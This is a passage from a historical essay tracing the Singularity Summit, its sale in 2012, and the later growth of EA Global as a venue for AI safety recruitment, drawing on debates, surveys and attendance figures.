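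Beckstead answered with an analogy to voting. In some swing states, he wrote, a single vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks voters are being mugged. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive, and he thought that mattered more than an election. A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving it should therefore be worth paying for too. Such a chance is equivalent to reducing the risk by one in a billion, which he believed a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do. He admitted the analogy was imperfect, since millions of people vote and few were working on existential risk.

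Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not bother him in themselves. He said that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but that he had no basis for estimating the Institute's chance of success. This argument about whether to fund AI safety took place in the comments of a blog, between two people who later helped shape how effective altruists funded it.

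The Summit does not seem to have introduced Karnofsky to Tallinn either. When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, he told them that he had not known about Tallinn and that talking to him might change his mind. Both men may have attended the 2010 Summit, but if so, they apparently did not meet.

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone that May, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the call. According to the record Karnofsky and Tallinn made, Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they expected, and the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off. He thought the Institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly"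 AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever happened.

In emails after the call, Karnofsky developed an objection that became central to his public critique a year later. He pointed out that Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. An advanced AI might likewise be a "tool", which calculates the best action and reports it, rather than an "agent", which carries it out. Tallinn thought such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple program that carried out its recommendations.

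Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, announced that GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He put the chance that switching on a Friendly AI would lead to catastrophe above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its design. He thought tools would be safer than agents, and that the Institute might be increasing the danger by neglecting tools. He suspected that withholding money from the Institute would do more for its mission than giving it. He still called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

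Karnofsky has described what changed his mind between 2013 and 2015. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in AI. They told him that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the Institute's concerns, or were afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular rebuttal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then got a much better reception than Karnofsky had expected. Progress in machine learning also persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools.

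The last big influence on Karnofsky was a conference the Future of Life Institute held in early 2015, where people working on AI discussed its risks. Reports from the meeting convinced him that the experts had not been holding back some strong counterargument. A Summit was unlikely to have shown him this, because its audience was a mix of investors, futurists and fans. If Tallinn and Tegmark met at the 2011 Summit, that Summit may have contributed indirectly to the 2015 conference, but both the meeting and its influence are guesses.

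Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015. Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority that year. He does not list the Summit among his reasons for changing his view.

### Kurzweil and the academics

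For years Karnofsky treated the lack of impressive expert endorsements as the most important fact about the Institute. He assumed that if AI researchers ignored its arguments, they probably had good reasons. The Institute's poor standing among academics therefore also hurt it with people like Karnofsky, who relied on their judgment.

Some supporters thought the Institute's associations hurt its reputation. Around 2010 one complained on LessWrong that academics often couldn't tell the Institute from Kurzweil's ventures, such as Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for two months and which many academics regarded as a scam. They heard about Kurzweil, the Summit and the Institute together, and assumed the Institute was behind all of it. Another commenter was embarrassed to mention either the Institute's full name or the Summit, because "singularity" made people think of cranks. A third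 disagreed, arguing that people would have found Friendly AI crazy under any name and that the Institute had to start from there.

Both explanations are plausible, and nobody measured how many researchers Kurzweil drove away. The Institute did face a trade-off, because Kurzweil helped to fill the hall and attract the press, but his name on the poster gave graduate students who wanted to be taken seriously some reason to stay away.

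The philosopher David Chalmers is the best counterexample. He was already famous for his work on consciousness when he spoke at the 2009 Summit. In 2010 he published a long paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He wrote in its first footnote that the invitation to speak had "spurred" him to think further about the subject. He also thanked many people at the event for discussing it with him, and Shulman and Vassar for their comments on the paper.

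Chalmers was already interested in the idea before the Summit. In a follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he wrote that he had begun thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s. He had argued for the possibility on Australian television in 1996, and came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website the following year. His case is a fairly clear example of the Summit deepening an existing interest, since the invitation led him to work out the argument after well over a decade of interest in the subject.

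The paper breaks the argument into steps that critics can challenge separately. The first is that there will be human-level AI, which Chalmers thought likely within centuries. The second is that within decades of that there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which he called AI+. The third is that within further decades there will be AI++, as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. The paper defines all three terms, although one sceptic who heard Chalmers present the argument complained that he refused to define them.

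Chalmers wanted to bring the subject to academic philosophers and scientists, and he had some success. The journal published 26 responses, including nine by academic philosophers and eight by AI researchers. He counted about fifteen as supportive or at least sympathetic and about seven as wholly sceptical. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations of the original paper.

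Four of the eight AI researchers, including Kurzweil, had already spoken at a Summit, but Bostrom was the only one of the nine philosophers who had. Daniel Dennett, one of the other philosophers, was sceptical but engaged briefly with the argument. Drew McDermott, one of the AI researchers, argued against spending much time on the singularity because environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more pressing. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

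## From the sale of the Summit to EA Global, 2012–2026

In mid-2012, the Institute began discussing an offer from Kurzweil's Singularity University to buy the Summit, the conference that had prompted Chalmers's paper. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on December 6, less than two months after the last Summit.

### Why the Institute sold

In a 2013 review of its outreach, MIRI said that it had entered talks to sell the Summit because Singularity University made an offer, and that it would have kept running the conference if nobody had bought it. The staff evidently still thought the Summit was worth running, but they thought the sale money and their own time would do more good elsewhere.

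Muehlhauser explained the sale in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which also launched the winter fundraiser. He wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs, and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The community had grown large enough to include researchers the Institute would want to hire, but the Institute lacked the money to pay them. Most of the proceeds from the sale therefore went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations. Neither the newsletter nor the buyer's announcement gave a price.

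Eight supporters offered to match up to $115,000 in donations that winter. They included Michael Blume, apparently the former Visiting Fellow, and, once again, Edwin Evans.

The Institute had already tried a different way of working with researchers in November 2012, a month after the last Summit, when four people spent a week in Berkeley on a single mathematical problem about Friendly AI. They were Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Barasz, who worked at Google, and Paul Christiano, who later became one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. The Institute mainly wanted to learn how big a research team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The participants thought their result was worth one to three papers. A week of shared work can show whether someone is able to do the research, which a weekend of talks for 800 people cannot. Timelines lists three more of these workshops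 by September 2013, and quotes a March 2014 newsletter in which MIRI said it had recently hired four researchers.

Singularity University also bought the Institute's name and web address, singularity.org, so the Institute had to rename itself. Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organizations. Some supporters had complained about that confusion for years. The Institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January 2013, partly because of the sale.

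Joshua Fox, who had followed the Institute since 2005, welcomed the deal in *The Singularity Wars* (2013). He wrote that the Summit "was always off-topic for SI". Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and even the Institute's own people often strayed from AI. He saw the Summit as a publicity device, in which famous scientists and inventors tacitly endorsed the Institute as serious by appearing on stage, even if they didn't share its views. One donor commented that giving stage time to people who mostly disagreed with the Institute had been bizarre, and expected to donate more now that the Institute had stopped.

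Fox's description fits the 2010 and 2011 programmes well, but fits the 2007 one less well. The breadth he disliked was also useful. Chalmers and Hassabis were outsiders in 2009 and 2010, and a conference limited to people who agreed with the Institute might not have invited either.

Singularity University, the new owner, planned a larger Summit organized around the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. It held none in 2013 and had still not set a date at the start of 2014. Events around the world later used the Singularity Summit name, including one in Madrid in November 2024 and others in South Africa, Brazil and India. They cover AI alongside robotics and biotechnology, but according to Timelines, Singularity University did not continue the original conference's tradition.

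### A year without a Summit

In 2013 MIRI had no big conference for the first time in eight years, and Muehlhauser described what it did instead. He distinguished direct outreach, which told people about the dangers of superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which interested them in a related subject, such as clear reasoning or effective altruism, in the hope that they would become interested in AI on their own.

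MIRI's direct outreach that year was modest. Muehlhauser estimated from memory that its general talks drew 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 40 and 15 at two smaller technology companies, and 50 at the Effective Altruism Summit, a new conference for that movement. The total was about 195, roughly a quarter of the audience at one of the later Singularity Summits. He knew of donations that had followed from the Effective Altruism Summit, but he had no specific evidence that the other talks had done more than keep MIRI in touch with people it already knew.

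He attributed the difference to "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between a listener's beliefs and the speaker's conclusion. Effective altruists already accepted that people should compare causes and take large, unlikely harms seriously. MIRI's staff tried several ways of presenting the problem at ordinary networking events and had almost no success.

Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had run into the same obstacle years before. His early appeals reached people who were interested in future technology rather than people who were good at reasoning, and their replies read like free association. Yudkowsky therefore wrote his blog posts on reasoning, known as the Sequences, and later the Harry Potter story, to attract different readers. The Summit also drew people interested in future technology, so if Muehlhauser was right, most of its audience were the wrong people to recruit.

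He had some evidence for this. When he noticed someone doing something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had got involved, going back to their first contact. The Harry Potter story had become the most common answer, followed by the Sequences. This was his impression rather than a count, and it came from a year with no Summit to mention, but it agrees with the survey of MIRI's larger donors.

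MIRI lost some public reach by giving up the Summit. In 2013 it held two events in the Bay Area, with about 65 and 75 guests, most of them close friends of the organization. It invited several major journalists to each, but neither event led to a major story, whereas *TIME* had covered the Summit. MIRI's newsletter gained subscribers slowly that year, from 9,152 in January to 10,024 in December.

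The Summit also deepened the interest of some people who had first found the community elsewhere, which a question about first contact would not show. Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer, discovered the community through the Harry Potter fan fiction and grew more interested in rationality over several years. In late 2012 he was transcribing videos of that year's Summit, and he told the Institute that the recording of Galef's talk had brought him close to tears.

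### A conference for people who already cared

People from the Singularity Summit's circle attended the first Effective Altruism Summit, a small event held in 2013. Tallinn, who had spoken at the last Singularity Summit, gave a keynote.

In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement, launched EA Global. The first three conferences took place within a month, at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, in Oxford and in Melbourne. One attendee remembers the catering at the more modest Melbourne event as carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus. This person arrived knowing nobody, but ten years later recognized many people in the conference photo who had since become colleagues and close friends.

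Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell spoke at the Google event, and a panel on the danger AI poses to human survival was one of the main attractions. Other sessions covered global poverty, animal advocacy and how to choose between causes. The journalist Dylan Matthews, writing for Vox, liked parts of the weekend but worried that the attention to existential risk would come at the expense of people in poverty.

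That mixture made EA Global a different kind of recruiting ground from the Singularity Summit. People who came to the Summit for the technology had to be persuaded that it was dangerous and that preventing the danger was worth their money or career. Those who came to EA Global because they cared about malaria might first encounter AI risk there, but they had already decided to give away money or change jobs, so they only had to be persuaded about AI.

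The Future of Life Institute sought to reach established AI researchers, whom neither conference had served well. It held invitation-only meetings for them in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The first helped persuade Karnofsky that the experts had no hidden rebuttal. The second produced the Asilomar Principles, a list of commitments for the safe development of AI. Tallinn later pointed out that the principle on human rights could by itself keep Chinese researchers from signing. Such meetings could make the subject respectable among people who already had laboratories and students, but newcomers could not attend by buying a ticket.

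### The Labenzes

Two people in particular connect the Singularity Summit to EA Global. One is Amy Labenz, then Amy Willey, who came to the Singularity Institute as an intern in September 2009. Within three months she had uncovered a theft of about $118,000, more than the whole 2007 Summit had cost, and the Institute hired her as chief compliance officer. She was executive producer of the last three Summits and left around the time of the sale. In 2016 she began working on EA Global, then in its second year, and she later became CEA's director of events.

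She has described the early EA Globals as scrappy and run by a tiny team, with her doing everything from negotiating venue contracts to calling every speaker. She also looked for staff among the volunteers. In 2017 she noted that Angelina Li had done well as a volunteer in Boston, and five years later she asked Li to consider joining the events team. Li now works in CEA's executive office and doubts that any of this would have happened if she hadn't volunteered.

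Nathan Labenz gave the opening remarks at the 2012 Summit, according to MIRI. In June 2018 he interviewed Tallinn on stage at EA Global in San Francisco. Tallinn said the field had far more talent and money than when he entered it, and that people could now talk about at least some version of AI safety in public without being ostracized. He also said he couldn't easily give more to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative because his share of its budget would become too large, and that it might help if other donors joined him. Andrew Critch, who worked at the initiative, was in the audience.

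Timelines says that EA Global inherited some of the Singularity Summit's characteristics. The Labenzes worked on both conferences, which is a good reason to believe this, but shared staff don't show that the two had the same effect.

### Two conferences compared

| | Singularity Summit | EA Global |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Futurists, investors, scientists, fans of Kurzweil, LessWrong readers | People already committed to effective altruism, or close to it |
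| Admission | Free in 2006, then anyone with a ticket | By application |
| Subject | Future technology, with some AI safety | Poverty, animals, AI and other risks, and how to choose between them |
| Format | Mostly talks, with meetings in the breaks and at parties | Talks and workshops, with many one-to-one meetings booked in advance |
| Scale | One a year for seven years, usually 500 to 1,000 people | 24 conferences by August 2025, some with over 1,000 people |
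| Measurement | Attendance, press coverage and revenue | Surveys just after each event and some months later |

The biggest change from the Summit to EA Global is the format. Hassabis spent a year working out how to get one minute with Thiel, whereas EA Global attendees message each other beforehand to arrange conversations, and organizers push newcomers to book as many as they can. When Frances Lorenz, who later joined the events team, flew from Canada to her first EA Global in 2021, she found that the head of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had written to her, offering advice because he had seen that she was trying to build an AI safety community.

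In August 2025, CEA reported that EA Global had drawn over 18,000 attendees since 2018. Those attendees had reported over 155,000 "meaningful connections", or roughly 8.6 each. On average, they rated the conferences five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time.

The Summit has no figure to compare with EA Global's 155,000 connections, because nobody asked its audience to count them. A comparison would be misleading anyway. EA Global admits people who have said what they hope to achieve there and encourages them to fill their days with meetings, so a high count partly reflects the format. Each attendee also decides what "meaningful" means. The total counts every connection equally, although one introduction like Hassabis's to Thiel could matter more than thousands of pleasant conversations. The 18,000 must also include many repeat visits, since regulars have attended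 ten or more of these events.

EA Global's organizers know that attendees' enthusiasm fades. Ollie Rodriguez, who leads CEA's program of AI events and writes online as OllieBase, says that people drop some of the plans they report at the end of a conference within months, but carry out many others. CEA sends follow-up surveys to find out which plans last, but far fewer people answer them. Rodriguez thinks it is more reliable to ask people who already do useful work how they came to it, without starting from any particular event.

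### How people say they got in

The most detailed survey of this kind is Open Philanthropy's, from late 2020. Most of its 217 respondents were working on or interested in "longtermist" causes, which aim to improve the far future and include AI safety. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers it expected to do the most good, and that most of the influences they described probably dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about the Singularity Summit, but it shows what a conference contributed once the movement had grown.

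Conferences played little part in first contact. Open Philanthropy found that respondents most often made first contact through a friend, partner or other personal contact (about 26%). The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where another person only made a recommendation. No single person had introduced more than two respondents. The other channels it discussed included websites, books, blogs, university classes and student groups, but no conferences.

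Conferences did better on the survey's question about what had helped people to have an impact. Respondents rated 34 organizations, written works and meeting places. Open Philanthropy gave one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", and deducted matching points for harm. CEA was among the strongest influences, though none received more than 10% of the points. Most of CEA's points came from EA Global and EAGx, a series of similar conferences run by local organizers. The works of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer were also in the top group.

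These scores are uncertain. People may credit an organization because they like it, and answers changed when the survey supplied a list of names. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth picked a top influence from the list that they had not mentioned when describing, unprompted, what had mattered most to them. The survey also missed almost everyone who had tried this kind of work and given up. Some credit for conferences may also be counted under other categories. When respondents named the biggest influences on their lives, about 30% of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign went to specific people, and respondents may have met some of them at an EA Global.

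The EA Survey is open to the whole movement, so it is broader but less focused on AI. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 58% of respondents said that the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, while 44% said this of personal contact and 37% of local or student groups. EA Global had become noticeably more important since 2020, when the pandemic forced it online.

The 2024 survey comes closer to separating how much conferences deepen people's involvement from how much they introduce people to each other. Asked what had helped them have an impact, 22.9% of respondents chose EA Global or EAGx, compared with 42.3% for personal contact and 34.1% for 80,000 Hours. Asked where they had made new personal connections, 31.6% chose the conferences, slightly more than chose any other source. Respondents could choose several answers, but the pattern fits what one would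 expect from the Summit's history, that conferences are weak at making first contact with people, useful for deepening their involvement, and strongest at introducing people who are already interested to each other.

80,000 Hours asked AI safety organizations what they wanted in new staff. In *Survey results* (2025), respondents strongly urged applicants to publish their work to show employers what they can do. 80,000 Hours also recommended EA Global as a way to meet these organizations. A job-seeker who attends for that reason already knows about AI safety and wants an introduction to employers.

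### EA Global and AI safety events in 2026

EA Global was still growing in the mid-2020s. The 2025 London conference was the largest yet, and attendees rated it higher than any before it. The movement's calendar, *Upcoming conferences*, listed EA Globals in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026 and London in May, along with EAGx events, including ones in Singapore, Amsterdam and India. CEA scheduled a third EA Global for New York in October.

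CEA now employs someone specifically to run events devoted to AI. It also organizes the Summit on Existential Security, a much smaller gathering for leaders in existential risk work, most of which concerns AI. Before the 2026 meeting, 59 attendees agreed to publish their answers to a survey. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100 was 25%.

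In 2012, Muehlhauser thought the field lacked only money. By 2026, the people at this meeting broadly agreed that it was short of talent, not funding. One respondent wanted recruiters to focus on experienced people who could start and lead organizations, because existing fellowships mostly acted as internship programs for the AI companies.

Some critics think such meetings have become too selective. One complained online that the organizers chose people partly for their beliefs, gave them memos by central figures in the same circle, and then reported their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organizer agreed that this effect was real but thought it was small, since many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter suggested checking whether the strongest critics of the consensus had been invited. He did not know the guest list, but guessed that the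 meeting would score "not great, not terrible". The critics he would have looked for included Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, and Vassar, its former president.
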